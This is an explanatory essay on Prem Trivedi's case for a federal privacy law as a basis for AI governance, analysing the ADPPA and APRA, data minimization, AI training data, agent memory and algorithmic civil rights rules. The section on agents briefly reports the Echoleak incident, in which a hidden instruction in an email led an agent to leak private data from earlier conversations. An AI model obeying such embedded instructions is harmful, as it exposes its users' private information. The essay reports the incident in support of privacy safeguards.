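# Prem Trivedi on comprehensive federal privacy law as a basis for AI governance

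## Who Prem Trivedi is and what he argues

Prem M. Trivedi is a lawyer who directs the Open Technology Institute (OTI), the technology policy program of the think tank New America. He argues that the United States needs a comprehensive federal privacy and data security law and cannot regulate artificial intelligence well without one. A comprehensive law applies to personal data across the economy instead of to a single industry. Congress has never passed one. It came closest with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 and the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) of 2024. Trivedi makes his fullest case in *Statement of Prem M. Trivedi* (2024), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on May 8, 2024, while APRA was still a draft.

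Trivedi has worked on privacy in government and at Meta, one of the world's largest collectors of personal data. He was a counselor and attorney-advisor at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. At Meta, he was a public policy advisor from December 2018 to February 2022, helping develop the company's privacy priorities and advising its product teams, according to American University Washington College of Law's *Prem M. Trivedi*. He later joined OTI and was its policy director by May 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *16th Annual Privacy Papers for Policymakers*, the program for a March 2026 award event, lists him as director. Still concerned about government surveillance, he warned in New America's *A Digital Equity Agenda for Democracy* that the new Trump administration might undermine encryption and expand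 surveillance.

### Privacy law without a general statute

US federal privacy law works sector by sector. Separate statutes cover banks, schools, websites that collect data from young children, and health records held by doctors and insurers. Shopping histories and fitness app readings often fall outside all of them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which in privacy cases has often meant holding companies to their own promises. States have filled part of the gap. At the May 2024 hearing, Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, a trade group, said he expected 19 states to have comprehensive privacy laws by the end of that month, covering more than 160 million people (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024). The count was nearly two dozen by April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy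 Agency Opposes ‘Weaker’ Federal Privacy Bill* (2026).

Where no stricter law applies, the working rule is notice and consent. A company publishes a privacy policy, the user agrees to it, and the company may then do what the policy describes. Trivedi calls this approach broken, partly because it would take hundreds of hours to read the policies an ordinary person encounters in a year. In 2019 one in five Americans told the Pew Research Center that they always or often read such policies, which Trivedi finds surprisingly high. By 2023 a majority were clicking "agree" without reading them.

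He also makes a technical point, which is harder to address with shorter or clearer privacy policies. A modern web page runs code from other companies, each of which can record who visits. A company with code on many sites can follow a person from one to the next, and data brokers can bundle and sell the results. The code loads silently, so a visitor would need special tools to find out which companies are present and would then have to research each one. That might be feasible for senate.gov, where Trivedi found code from two outside parties, but many popular news sites load code from dozens.

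An older approach puts more responsibility on the organizations that keep records. In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published five fair information practices for computerized files. There should be no secret record systems. People should be able to find out what a file about them contains and how an organization uses it, prevent information they gave for one purpose from being used for another without their consent, and correct mistakes. Organizations should keep the data reliable and guard against misuse. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development later built on these principles in its privacy guidelines, and the European Union, Brazil and India have since put versions of them into law.

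Trivedi uses this lineage to argue that data minimization, the rule that a company may collect, use, share and keep only the data it needs, is neither foreign nor new. The history only partly supports this, because explicit limits on collection came after the 1973 list. That list restricts the reuse of data more clearly than its collection, and it allows reuse with consent.

### The two bills

In June 2022, Representatives Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican, released a draft of the ADPPA with Senator Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican. Pallone introduced it as H.R. 8152, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 on July 20. But House leaders never brought it to the floor, and Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, did not back it. The bill lapsed when that Congress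 ended in January 2023.

Cantwell's position changed with APRA. She and McMorris Rodgers, who by then chaired the House committee, released the draft in April 2024. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, called it a legitimate opportunity to pass meaningful legislation. McMorris Rodgers introduced the bill as H.R. 8818 in June. Her committee scheduled a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on it, for June 27, but its leaders cancelled the meeting and APRA went no further. Johnson (2026), in *State Privacy Laws Show the SECURE Data Act’s Merits and Political Appeal*, blames the repeated failures largely on disputes over whether federal law should displace state law and whether individuals should be able to sue. The House Republicans' SECURE Data Act of April 2026 has revived both disputes without the earlier cooperation between the parties. Fitzgerald (2026), in testimony for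 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, describes the process behind the SECURE Data Act as one-sided.

Trivedi does not appear to have published anything on the ADPPA in 2022. OTI's view of that bill comes from David Morar, then its senior policy analyst. In *Experts Provide Early Analysis of the American Privacy Rights Act*, Morar (2024) recalled arguing for the ADPPA at every public event where he had spoken since summer 2022. He regarded both bills as negotiated compromises that fell short of a full regulatory regime, and thought advocates should accept that while pushing for better terms.

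Morar also gave the Open Technology Institute's official response to APRA in *OTI Welcomes the New Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2024). He said the bill was broadly based on the ADPPA and shared its main elements: data minimization, civil rights protections online, universal opt-outs, a right to sue, and rights to see, correct, export and delete one's data. He noted that APRA went further on lawsuits and on displacing state law but left out the ADPPA's provisions on children. The statement also called a comprehensive privacy law "necessary" for governing AI, a month before Trivedi made the argument to the Senate.

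### The argument in the Senate testimony

The hearing was about data security, and AI had a small place in Trivedi's case. None of the four key points in New America's *Testimony Emphasizes Importance of Data Security Standards* (2024) mentions it. The argument about AI takes up one paragraph of the written text, with some survey figures and a closing remark to support it. Joined to what Trivedi writes elsewhere in the testimony about consent and minimization, it goes like this:

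1. Many AI models need huge data sets for their training. This is especially true of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many tasks.
2. Companies are therefore racing to acquire more data, and the race puts growing pressure on privacy and security. Trivedi cites a *New York Times* investigation from April 2024 into how large technology companies cut corners to get training data.
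3. Individuals cannot control this through consent, because they can neither read the notices nor see most of the companies involved. Sector laws do not close the gap, since nearly every institution holds sensitive data and some of that data falls outside any privacy law.
4. A duty to minimize data moves the burden from the individual to the company. It also works early, because companies cannot misuse, and hackers cannot steal, data that a company never collected.
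5. A federal baseline for privacy and data security is therefore "foundational to ethically and effectively regulating AI development".

The third step needs the most reconstruction, because Trivedi's examples of failed consent are websites and phone apps, and he does not apply them to model training. But the point extends naturally, since someone whose old forum posts end up in a training set will usually have had no notice from the developer and no chance to refuse.

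The argument has a larger gap just before its conclusion. The first four steps give good reasons to restrict what companies do with personal data, and AI makes those reasons more pressing. But a conclusion about regulating AI also requires the premise that controlling personal data lets government influence AI development in ways other rules would not. That is plausible for harms that start with personal data, such as leaks and profiling. It is much less plausible for a model that helps someone write malicious software, which it could learn to do without personal data. Trivedi does not discuss harms of this second kind.

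The senators asked mostly practical questions. John Hickenlooper, the Colorado Democrat in the chair, asked how a national standard would benefit consumers. In the exchange Hendrix transcribes, Trivedi answered in part that many small businesses do not want to hoard data but fear a competitive disadvantage if they hold back, so a common rule would let them collect less. Hickenlooper said he hoped so, but noted that people talked less about minimization as AI made all data look valuable. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked what a "strong and flexible" standard would look like in law. Trivedi named practices that nearly any firm could adopt, such as limiting which employees can open which files, and pointed to APRA as a promising text. He had no template for small businesses and offered to come back to the senators with one.

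### What "foundational" means

Trivedi's key word could mean that privacy law is a precondition, so AI rules will fail until Congress passes it. It could also mean that privacy law is one component of AI governance among others, or that a good privacy law would leave little need for a separate AI law.

Almost nothing suggests that Trivedi sees privacy law as a substitute for AI regulation. In the sentence that mentions the privacy baseline, he treats the two as separate tasks, first noting a broad consensus on the need to regulate AI and then complaining that the debate sometimes overlooks that baseline. In his introduction, he calls privacy and security protections "a key foundation" of responsible AI regulation, which allows for other foundations. New America's AI topic page also lists three short pieces by Trivedi from early 2024, on privacy trends for the year, on guardrails that protect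 democracy, and on the importance of federal privacy legislation and "algorithmic accountability mechanisms". The last piece, at least in the institute's summary, puts privacy law beside rules for automated systems.

It is harder to tell whether Trivedi considers privacy law a precondition for AI governance or a component of it, because his wording shifted. When he spoke to the subcommittee, he replaced "foundational" with "essential". The trade publication Nextgov/FCW quoted that version, and New America's *Large-Language Models Demand Huge Amounts of Data* (2024) reproduces it. "Essential" is the stronger word, and it agrees with Morar's "necessary". If privacy law is essential, AI regulation without it will be defective. But neither man asks Congress to hold back AI bills until a privacy bill passes. The text best supports reading privacy law as a necessary component of AI governance,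 needed alongside other measures but not necessarily enacted before them. The claim is also about AI development, the stage at which companies gather data and train models. Trivedi says much less about what happens when a bank or an employer uses a finished model.

Others in the debate have made claims of different strength. Kerry (2023), in *How privacy legislation can help address AI*, a Brookings Institution commentary, presents comprehensive privacy legislation as a "starting point" for AI policy and points to the ADPPA's provisions on algorithms. The Senate Commerce Committee's record shows that Cantwell, opening a full committee hearing in July 2024, described AI as an "accelerant" to the urgency of privacy legislation. This is the most modest claim, since it makes AI a reason to pass a privacy law but leaves open whether AI regulation depends on one. Other testimony submitted to the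 committee calls a privacy mandate a "foundational toolkit" for holding AI companies to account, but the mandate it describes would already be partly an AI law because it includes algorithmic impact assessments and protections against discrimination. Trivedi's written baseline is narrower, consisting of privacy and data security, although he too listed civil rights protections among APRA's essential elements when Hickenlooper asked him about the bill.

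### The survey evidence

Trivedi devotes a full section of the testimony to public opinion. His main source is a 2023 Pew survey in which 72 percent of Americans, including 68 percent of Republicans and 78 percent of Democrats, wanted more regulation of what companies do with personal data. In the same survey, 67 percent said they understood little or nothing about what companies were doing with their data. Among those who had heard of AI, 70 percent had little or no trust in companies to make responsible decisions about using it in their products. Trivedi adds a survey by the technology company Cisco in which 60 percent of consumers worldwide said that organizations' use of AI had already eroded their trust. He also cites a 2023 survey of 250 business leaders by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 70 percent said their companies had increased data collection over the previous year.

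These numbers are good evidence that both Republicans and Democrats want more regulation, but they do not show which regulation people want. Trivedi writes that most Americans are clear that the way forward involves data minimization, but the figures he gives measure worry about data collection and support for regulation in general, and none comes from a question about minimization itself. The figures also do not show whether people would want a federal law that weakened a stronger one in their own state, the choice that has divided Congress.

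The link to AI is even weaker. Trivedi writes that concern about privacy is damaging trust in AI, but the Pew results he cites show only that privacy concerns and distrust of AI coexist. People may distrust AI companies because they fear for their jobs or have seen chatbots make things up, and a privacy law would do little about either.

### A later complication

Trivedi returned to consent in *AI Agents and Memory*, a New America brief he wrote with Matt Steinberg, then a policy fellow at OTI. The brief is about AI agents, which carry out tasks by connecting to a person's calendar, email, medical records and other services, and which remember what they find. One instruction can set off actions the user never sees across dozens of services. An agent that once helped someone find a physical therapist might use that fact months later while filling out a disability application. Steinberg and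 Trivedi conclude that consent becomes "even more hollow" under these conditions, which strengthens the third step of the 2024 argument.

The same brief makes the fourth step harder. Minimization depends on a company being able to say what data a given function needs, but an agent is useful largely because it carries context from one task to another. Steinberg and Trivedi accept that minimization becomes increasingly difficult to audit or enforce in such a system. They still want oversight to start from existing privacy frameworks, and they add dashboards where users can view and delete what an agent remembers, default time limits on keeping health and financial data, and modes without memory for high-stakes settings. They also ask for updated consent rules, although Trivedi had told the Senate that meaningful consent might not be achievable in most online activity. Their recommendations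 do not include a comprehensive federal privacy statute.

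## Limits on data collection and what they would mean for AI

Trivedi's definition of data minimization fits in a sentence, but a bill has to specify which data the rule covers and what counts as needing that data. Those choices largely determine how much AI training the rule would apply to.

### The rule in the ADPPA

The *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (ADPPA, 2022), in the version the committee reported to the full U.S. House of Representatives, applies to "covered data", which is information that identifies a person or a personal device, or that someone could reasonably link to one, alone or in combination with other information. An email address qualifies, and so does a company's guess about a customer's income based on their purchases. The definition excludes employee data, de-identified data, publicly available information, and inferences from several independent public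 sources, unless those inferences reveal something sensitive.

The exclusions for public and de-identified data matter most for AI. Publicly available information includes material on any website open to all of the public, even if they must pay or log in, provided the company has reason to believe the material is lawfully public. De-identified data is information that nobody could reasonably link to a particular person or device. A company that relies on this exclusion must take technical measures against re-identification, publicly promise not to attempt it, and bind anyone who receives the data to the same terms.

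Under section 101 of the bill, a company may collect, process or transfer covered data only as far as is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a specific product or service that the person has requested, or to carry out one of 17 permitted purposes. Most of these purposes are routine, such as completing a purchase, honoring a warranty or preventing fraud. Others are broader and let a company use data it already lawfully holds to improve the product for which it collected the data and, within limits, to target advertising. The bill departs from notice and consent mainly by leaving consent off the list, so a company must still meet the test even if a user clicks "agree".

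Section 102 has a stricter rule for sensitive data, which includes health details, precise location, biometrics, private messages, race, and records of someone's browsing across other companies' sites. A company may collect or process such data only where "strictly necessary" for a requested product or for one of 14 of the permitted purposes. Those 14 include product improvement but not mergers or the two advertising purposes. As an extra safeguard, a business would usually still need the person's express consent to pass sensitive data to another company.

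### What APRA changed

The *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), which McMorris Rodgers introduced in June 2024, keeps this structure but tightens the general test. A company's use of data must be "necessary, proportionate, and limited", and if the company relies on a permitted purpose, it must be able to show that it meets that standard. Jerome (2024), in *Can the American Privacy Rights Act Accomplish Data Minimization?*, called these provisions the most consequential part of the April draft and thought that dropping the word "reasonably" left companies less discretion. He also noticed that the draft still required the FTC to issue guidance on what was "reasonably necessary and proportionate", the older and weaker wording. The June bill corrected this.

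The biggest change for AI concerns product improvement. The ADPPA would have let a company improve a product with data that still identified its users. APRA mentions product development only as a reason to de-identify data. A company may de-identify lawfully collected data, then use the result to build or improve its products. In the U.S. Senate text of the April draft, scientific research also had to use de-identified data. The June bill added public-interest research and medical research as separate permitted purposes, raising the total from 15 to 17.

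APRA is looser than the ADPPA in other respects. It drops the "strictly necessary" test for sensitive data and applies the general test to most of it, usually requiring consent before a transfer to a third party. Only biometric and genetic data require consent at collection. APRA also exempts businesses with average revenue of up to $40 million that handle data on no more than 200,000 people a year and do not sell it, with some allowances for billing and web analytics. A young AI company could qualify for this exemption.

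### The case for the rule and the comparison with Europe

Trivedi favors minimization because it moves the burden from users to companies, and because nobody can misuse or steal data that a company never collected. Trivedi thinks this security benefit matters especially for schools and hospitals, which hold sensitive records and differ widely in their technical capacity.

The other witnesses at the hearing accepted data minimization as a security practice. But for AI, limits on personal data have to take effect before training, because deleting the original files afterward does not remove what a model has learned, and language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data.

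Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked the witnesses what Congress should learn from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. According to Hendrix's transcript, Trivedi praised its uniform standard but said that it has "probably not been strong enough on data minimization". He thought it arguably gave companies too much say over what minimization means, and that an American law could do better.

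The GDPR's structure partly supports this criticism. Companies must limit data to what their purposes require, but they choose the purposes. They may also process data without consent where they have a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not override, and they are the ones who first assess whether that is so. Jerome notes that data brokers have praised this test for accommodating innovation, while the digital rights group Access Now objects that it lets companies decide when their own interests outweigh people's rights. A fixed list of purposes, as in the American bills, gives companies less discretion.

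But Trivedi's own wording would give companies back some of that discretion. Both bills measure necessity against a product that the individual *requested*, while the standard in his written testimony would let companies collect what is reasonably necessary for the products and services they *offer*. A company that offers a language model could argue that almost any text is necessary to build it. A similar problem came up when Trivedi told Senator Welch that small businesses could "think hard about what they really need". Welch replied that the legislation had to determine that. Trivedi agreed that Congress should set common basic requirements, but he wanted flexibility in how businesses of different sizes met them.

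### How the bills would treat an AI developer's data

Suppose an AI developer wants to train a language model on scraped public web pages, its users' chat logs, and phone location records from a data broker. The developer is too large to qualify for APRA's small business exemption.

Most scraped web pages would fall outside both bills. Blogs, news articles and open forums are publicly available information, so the minimization test would not apply to them. Even a forum post in which someone describes their own illness would be exempt, because sensitive data is a type of covered data and public information is not covered data. Both bills would still cover face templates that a company makes from public photographs, and posts that the author has restricted to a chosen audience. APRA would also cover posts restricted by a default setting. If a developer used public posts to infer that someone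 was ill, the inference could also be covered.

Under the ADPPA, public information loses its exclusion when a company combines it with covered data. If the developer matched its users' accounts to their public posts, those posts would become covered. It is less clear whether putting scraped pages and chat logs into the same training set would count as combining them. On a strict reading it would, and the bill would then cover much scraped text. APRA's narrower wording, which applies to covered data "created through the combination", makes that reading harder to defend.

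Chat logs are covered data as long as the developer can link them to a person or device. The developer may process them to answer the user, since that is the service the user requested, but training is a separate use. Under the ADPPA, the developer could rely on the permission to "develop, maintain, repair, or enhance" the product for which it collected the data. That would probably cover training the next version of the same chatbot, but not an unrelated hiring tool. A foundation model is harder to classify because the developer may sell it as a chatbot, a coding assistant and a service for other businesses.

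Many chats also contain health or other sensitive information. To train on those chats, the developer would have to show that they were strictly necessary, which would be difficult if it could train a similar model without them.

APRA would have been tougher, because the developer would have had to de-identify the logs first or argue that training was necessary to "maintain" the service. De-identifying free text is difficult because removing a user's name may achieve little if they have also described their employer, their town and a rare disease. But if the developer succeeded, the minimization rule would no longer apply.

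The developer's plan to buy location records from a broker would almost certainly fail under both bills. They define collection to include buying, so the developer would have to meet the test itself, even though the broker gathered the data. Records that place a phone within 1,850 feet count as sensitive. The people carrying the phones have requested nothing from the developer, and the ADPPA's permission to use data for product improvement covers only the product for which a company originally collected the data. The broker would also generally need each person's express consent to sell the records.

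APRA closes two possible ways around this. Sensitive data from a broker does not count as publicly available information, and a company may de-identify data only if it collected that data lawfully. The developer could still buy data that was already de-identified, such as hourly visitor counts for a shopping district. A public-interest research project might qualify for an exception under either bill, but an ordinary commercial training run would not.

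Trivedi used foundation models to show why AI makes minimization more urgent, but neither bill would have done much to restrict the use of public web text, which makes up a large part of the models' training data. The bills would have had more effect on what companies do with their own users' data, although the ADPPA would have allowed much of that. Their strongest effect would have been on the trade in location and browsing records, which are more useful for profiling people than for training a model to write.

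To cover scraping, a privacy law would need a narrower exclusion for public information, and Trivedi's testimony does not propose one. Narrowing the exclusion would require care because search engines, archives and researchers also depend on public information.

### Objections from both sides

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank often skeptical of strict privacy rules, argues that minimization hinders innovation because companies cannot always know in advance which data will prove valuable. Machine learning strengthens this objection because one of its main uses is finding patterns nobody had thought to look for. Parker, the security industry's witness, told the senators there were legitimate questions about whether a fixed list of purposes would become too narrow. Jerome had a similar concern about the April draft, which let the FTC issue guidance but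 gave it no clear way to add purposes. He also predicted a conflict between people who wanted privacy law to serve as a baseline for AI regulation and companies that wanted to redefine personal data because of AI. The June version of APRA added a section headed "Innovation rulemakings".

Trivedi replies that minimization is flexible and that Google and Meta already include it in their privacy principles. This is weak evidence about how much minimization would burden companies, because they can easily follow a principle that they interpret themselves. A better reply is that the bills permit companies to use data for certain purposes. Sam Kaplan of Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, said at the hearing that its AI tools helped detect 2.3 million new attacks a day, and he praised APRA for allowing companies to use data for security. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center warned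 that minimization could help criminals if it restricted data for identity checks, but both bills permit the use of data to prevent fraud. Bias testing is a harder case, since it may require sensitive data that a minimization rule discourages companies from holding.

Jennifer King and Caroline Meinhardt make nearly the opposite objection in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (2024), a Stanford white paper. They argue that privacy laws based on the fair information practices regulate AI indirectly but cannot contain the race for data or the wider harms that follow. A right to see or delete their own data does little to help people when a company can infer things about them from data about others. King and Meinhardt recommend making data collection opt-in by default, regulating the whole supply chain of AI training data, and supporting intermediaries that could manage data on people's behalf.

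Their criticism weakens the case for individual rights more than the case for minimization, which binds a company even if no user files a request. Fitzgerald's testimony on the SECURE Data Act similarly contrasts rights that put the burden on consumers with clear rules that protect a "collective right to privacy". But the point about the supply chain also applies to the ADPPA and APRA, since both would have allowed most scraped text.

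Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the large AI companies, is more confident in privacy law. Kak, who testified at the Senate Commerce Committee's July 2024 hearing on privacy and AI, argues that privacy regulation is already AI regulation. The chat logs and location records support this view because ordinary minimization rules would have changed what a developer could use for training. For the scraped pages, the claim depends heavily on a bill's definitions.

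Even a law that covered scraping would not govern risks that do not depend on personal data, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Data minimization would limit what an attacker using the model could steal, but addressing the risk itself requires other tools, such as testing models before release and controlling access to them.

### Agents, memory and the Model Context Protocol

Trivedi's brief with Matt Steinberg moves from the development of AI to its use. It focuses on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI systems connect to outside tools and data through a common interface. Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation now manages it, according to an issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI.

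Steinberg and Trivedi argue that MCP changes where software keeps its memory. Privacy law developed around separate apps, each holding its own data. Cloud storage and outside vendors had already blurred the boundaries between apps, but an agent can cross them routinely. To book a doctor's appointment, it might take someone's preferred hours from a calendar, their usual transit route from a navigation app and their insurance details from a health app, without asking the person about any of them. Rules that limit data to a purpose fixed in advance are poorly suited to agents that combine data this way.

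The brief identifies several resulting risks. Users may be unable to find out what an agent remembers. The agent may infer an illness from a calendar entry and pass it to an unrelated service, or notice that someone spends impulsively when overbooked, which a seller could exploit. End-to-end encryption does not keep messages private from the agent, which has to read them in plain text to summarize them. Persistent memory also gives attackers more to steal. In the Echoleak incident, which the brief dates to 2024, a hidden instruction in an email caused an agent to leak private information from earlier conversations.

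Besides the dashboards and retention limits that give users more control, Steinberg and Trivedi propose safeguards in the infrastructure. Developers would separate memory by user, session and tool, and tag data by purpose so the system could check the tags at each access. They would also keep cryptographically signed logs of what agents do. Federal agencies would develop baseline standards for MCP. Users would be able to move their agent's memory to a competing service, so a company could not keep customers merely because it knew them best. Steinberg and Trivedi put transparency before portability, reasoning that people gain little from moving data they cannot see.

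This usefully extends the 2024 position. Trivedi's earlier remedy was mainly for companies to hold less data, whereas much of the new one controls where data can go after a company has it. Purpose tags and separate memories are a form of minimization for products that need to retain data. They conflict somewhat with the portability proposal, because a complete, portable record of someone's life would also be valuable to a thief.

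The two failed bills would have addressed part of this problem. Both generally required express consent before a company transferred sensitive data to a third party, which could stop an agent's developer from passing a health detail to an unrelated shopping service. Their necessity test would have been less effective because it depends on the specific product or service a person requested, and a request like "sort out my benefits" has no obvious limit. The developer could argue that it needed to keep almost any data to fulfill that request. Steinberg and Trivedi's default retention limits for health and financial data would constrain the developer more firmly, because they would not depend on how broadly it interpreted the request.

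## Civil rights rules for algorithms

Data minimization limits what data a company may hold, but it does little for someone whose landlord or lender holds only the data it needs and uses it unfairly. The ADPPA and the first drafts of APRA addressed this in a section headed "Civil rights and algorithms", which would have banned discriminatory uses of data and required companies to examine their automated systems for harm. This section is the part of the two bills closest to direct AI regulation, because it covers how companies design and use the systems themselves.

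Trivedi supported these rules clearly but briefly. According to Hendrix's transcript of the May 2024 hearing, Trivedi told Hickenlooper that APRA included "some of the necessary pillars of sound privacy legislation". He named strong data minimization, "online civil rights protections" and people's rights over their own data. He did not mention algorithms in that answer or describe what the protections should contain. He raised only one concern, that APRA might take too much privacy authority from the Federal Communications Commission.

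### The ban on discrimination

Section 207 of the ADPPA, as the committee sent it to the full U.S. House of Representatives, would have barred companies and their contractors from handling covered data in a way that "discriminates in or otherwise makes unavailable the equal enjoyment of goods or services". The protected traits were race, color, religion, national origin, sex and disability. Section 13 of APRA's April 2024 draft repeats the ban and extends it to keeping data.

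Both bills exempt private clubs. They also let companies use data to test themselves for unlawful discrimination, or to diversify a pool of applicants or customers. APRA adds an exception for advertising economic opportunities to underrepresented groups.

The ban would have applied equally to a clerk using a spreadsheet and a machine learning model, but only when they used covered data. Both bills exclude the data that employers collect from job applicants, so the ban would largely not have covered employers' résumé-screening software, although hiring is one of the best-known settings for algorithmic bias.

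### Assessments, evaluations and the opt-out

The remaining duties concern "covered algorithms". The ADPPA defines these as systems that use machine learning or a similarly complex technique to make decisions, or help people make decisions, using covered data. They include systems that rank or recommend content. APRA drops the complexity requirement and adds statistical methods, so it would also cover simpler scoring formulas.

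The ADPPA would have required an annual impact assessment from "large data holders", meaning companies with at least $250 million in revenue, data on more than five million people and sensitive data on more than 200,000. The duty applied to any algorithm that posed a "consequential risk of harm". The company would have had to describe:

- how it designed the algorithm and what it uses it for
- the data that goes in, including any training data, and the outputs
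- whether the algorithm is necessary and proportionate to its purpose
- what the company is doing to reduce potential harms

The listed harms include harms to minors and unfair access to housing, education, employment, healthcare, insurance or credit. They also include disparate impact, which means worse results for one group, whether or not anyone intended them. For disparate impact, the bills add political party registration to the six protected traits.

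The ADPPA did not define "consequential risk of harm". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expressed concern about this in *Breaking Down the American Privacy Rights Act Discussion Draft* (2024). APRA's April draft tied the phrase to the list of harms.

The ADPPA and APRA also required developers to evaluate an algorithm's design and training data before releasing it, whether or not they were large data holders. The ADPPA limited this duty to algorithms meant for "consequential decisions", while APRA applied it to every covered algorithm but let the FTC exempt those with little risk. Under either bill, an online lender that built a loan-screening tool on a foundation model would have had to evaluate the tool. A bank would not, because both bills exclude banks, which are exempt from the FTC's authority. It is less clear that the foundation model's developer would have had to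 evaluate the model, since a general-purpose model does not make decisions about people until someone uses it for that.

Companies would have sent both documents to the FTC within 30 days and given them to Congress on request. They could have chosen whether to publish a summary and left trade secrets out of it. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) listed this among the bill's protections for companies, along with permission to assess only the parts of an algorithm that might contribute to harm. The FTC and state attorneys general would have enforced the section, and the FTC would have passed evidence of discrimination to the agencies that enforce civil rights law. Under APRA, individuals could have sued over violations of the ban but not over a missing or careless assessment.

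One weakness is that companies would have assessed their own algorithms. The section did not require a company to withdraw an algorithm after finding a disparity, though the FTC could use the assessment as evidence that the company had broken the ban. A revised APRA draft of May 21, 2024 added some outside scrutiny. According to the *American Privacy Rights Act cheat sheet*, large data holders that used AI for consequential decisions would have had to either commission an independent audit or send annual internal assessments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department.

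APRA also added a right that the ADPPA lacked. Anyone using a covered algorithm to make or support a consequential decision would have had to notify the people affected, explain how the algorithm worked and what outcomes were possible, and let them opt out. Consequential decisions included those about housing, jobs, education, healthcare, insurance and credit. But the section did not specify what should replace the algorithm, so someone who opted out had no express right to careful human review.

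### An example: scoring tenants

Suppose a company sells landlords a score based on rental applicants' income, credit history and past eviction cases. The company never asks about race. Landlords who follow the score reject 40 percent of Black applicants and 20 percent of white applicants.

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 already forbids landlords to refuse tenants because of race, and in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) the Supreme Court held that the act also covers unjustified disparate impact. An applicant rejected because of a tenant-screening score would have to show that the score caused the racial disparity. The landlord could reply that the score serves a legitimate purpose, such as predicting unpaid rent, but the applicant could still win by identifying a less discriminatory way to achieve that purpose.

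In practice, applicants rarely get that far, because they see their own rejection but not the pattern across hundreds of others, and they may not know that a score exists. Tech Policy Press' *US Congress Must Restore Fairness Protections to Privacy Bill*, a June 2024 commentary, argues more broadly that discrimination laws for housing, employment and credit are poorly enforced and hard for victims to use. Federal enforcement has since become less likely, because an April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

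The bills would have helped mainly by producing information. The scoring company would have had to examine its training data before selling the tool and, if it was large enough, file annual assessments. Under APRA, applicants would have learned that an algorithm was involved. Even small landlords would have had to give this notice, because the opt-out section applied to any "entity", not just companies above the bill's size threshold. But opting out might have been risky if the landlord had ten other applicants.

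The ban would also have applied expressly to the company behind the score. How far the Fair Housing Act applies to such companies has been disputed. In 2023 a federal judge in Massachusetts allowed rejected applicants to pursue a disparate-impact claim against the screening company SafeRent, which settled the following year.

APRA treats a company that follows the privacy requirements of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs tenant-screening reports, as complying with APRA's "related provisions" for the same data. The credit law mostly concerns accuracy and access, so a ban on discrimination is probably not a related provision, but a screening company would have had reason to argue that it was.

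It is uncertain whether an unintended disparity would have violated the ban itself. The applicant could point to the phrase "otherwise makes unavailable", which closely follows wording in the Fair Housing Act that the Supreme Court read in 2015 as referring to consequences rather than intent. But section 207 uses the term "disparate impact" only in the assessment duties, and a court could infer that Congress deliberately left it out of the ban. A sentence in the bill could have settled the question, but without one, the applicant seems to have the better argument.

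### Testing for bias with less data

To find the gap between Black and white applicants, someone has to know which applicants are Black. This conflicts with data minimization, which discourages companies from collecting such information.

The best evidence of the conflict comes from Stanford HAI's *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off* (2023), which examines federal agencies. These agencies have worked under a form of data minimization since the Privacy Act of 1974. When President Biden ordered agencies to check their programs for unequal treatment, 21 of 25 reported substantial problems with data. Agencies also need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act before adding questions to many forms, so minimization was not the only obstacle. Companies face different rules but would run into the same basic problem.

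The ADPPA's exception for self-testing would not let companies use data on race to test for bias, because it lifts only the ban on discrimination. Race is also sensitive data, so the bill's "strictly necessary" test would still apply, and bias testing is not among the permitted purposes. Companies could not avoid this restriction by estimating race from names and addresses, because data processed to identify a sensitive trait is also sensitive.

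A company's best argument would be that it needed the data to comply with a legal obligation, which is a permitted purpose. A large data holder that must report on disparate impact can hardly do so without measuring it. A landlord who only wanted to check a purchased score would have a weaker case. APRA's April draft applied a looser test to most data about race, but it did not list bias testing as a permitted purpose either.

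Congress could fix this by adding bias testing to the list, with conditions such as storing the data separately and keeping it out of individual decisions. The European Union's AI Act already includes a similar, limited permission for high-risk systems. Stanford HAI recommends changing privacy rules to allow secure collection of demographic data.

### The deletion of the rules in June 2024

The next APRA draft, dated June 20, 2024, left out the civil rights section. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the draft also dropped the impact assessments and the opt-out. Free Press' *Last-Minute Changes to New Privacy Bill Eliminate Essential Civil-Rights Safeguards* (2024) attributes the change to McMorris Rodgers and Pallone, the bill's House sponsors. Pallone had introduced the ADPPA with much the same rules two years earlier. The sponsors were probably trying to win over House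 Republican leaders, who controlled whether the bill got a floor vote.

Civil rights groups responded within a day. The media and telecommunications task force of The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called the deletion "completely unacceptable" in *Civil Rights Advocates Decry Removal of Civil Rights Protections in APRA* (2024). Later, 56 of the coalition's members asked the committee to postpone its markup, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *Stakeholders consider impacts of latest APRA draft text*. The coalition argued that people who are denied an opportunity gain little from learning that the denial happened privately.

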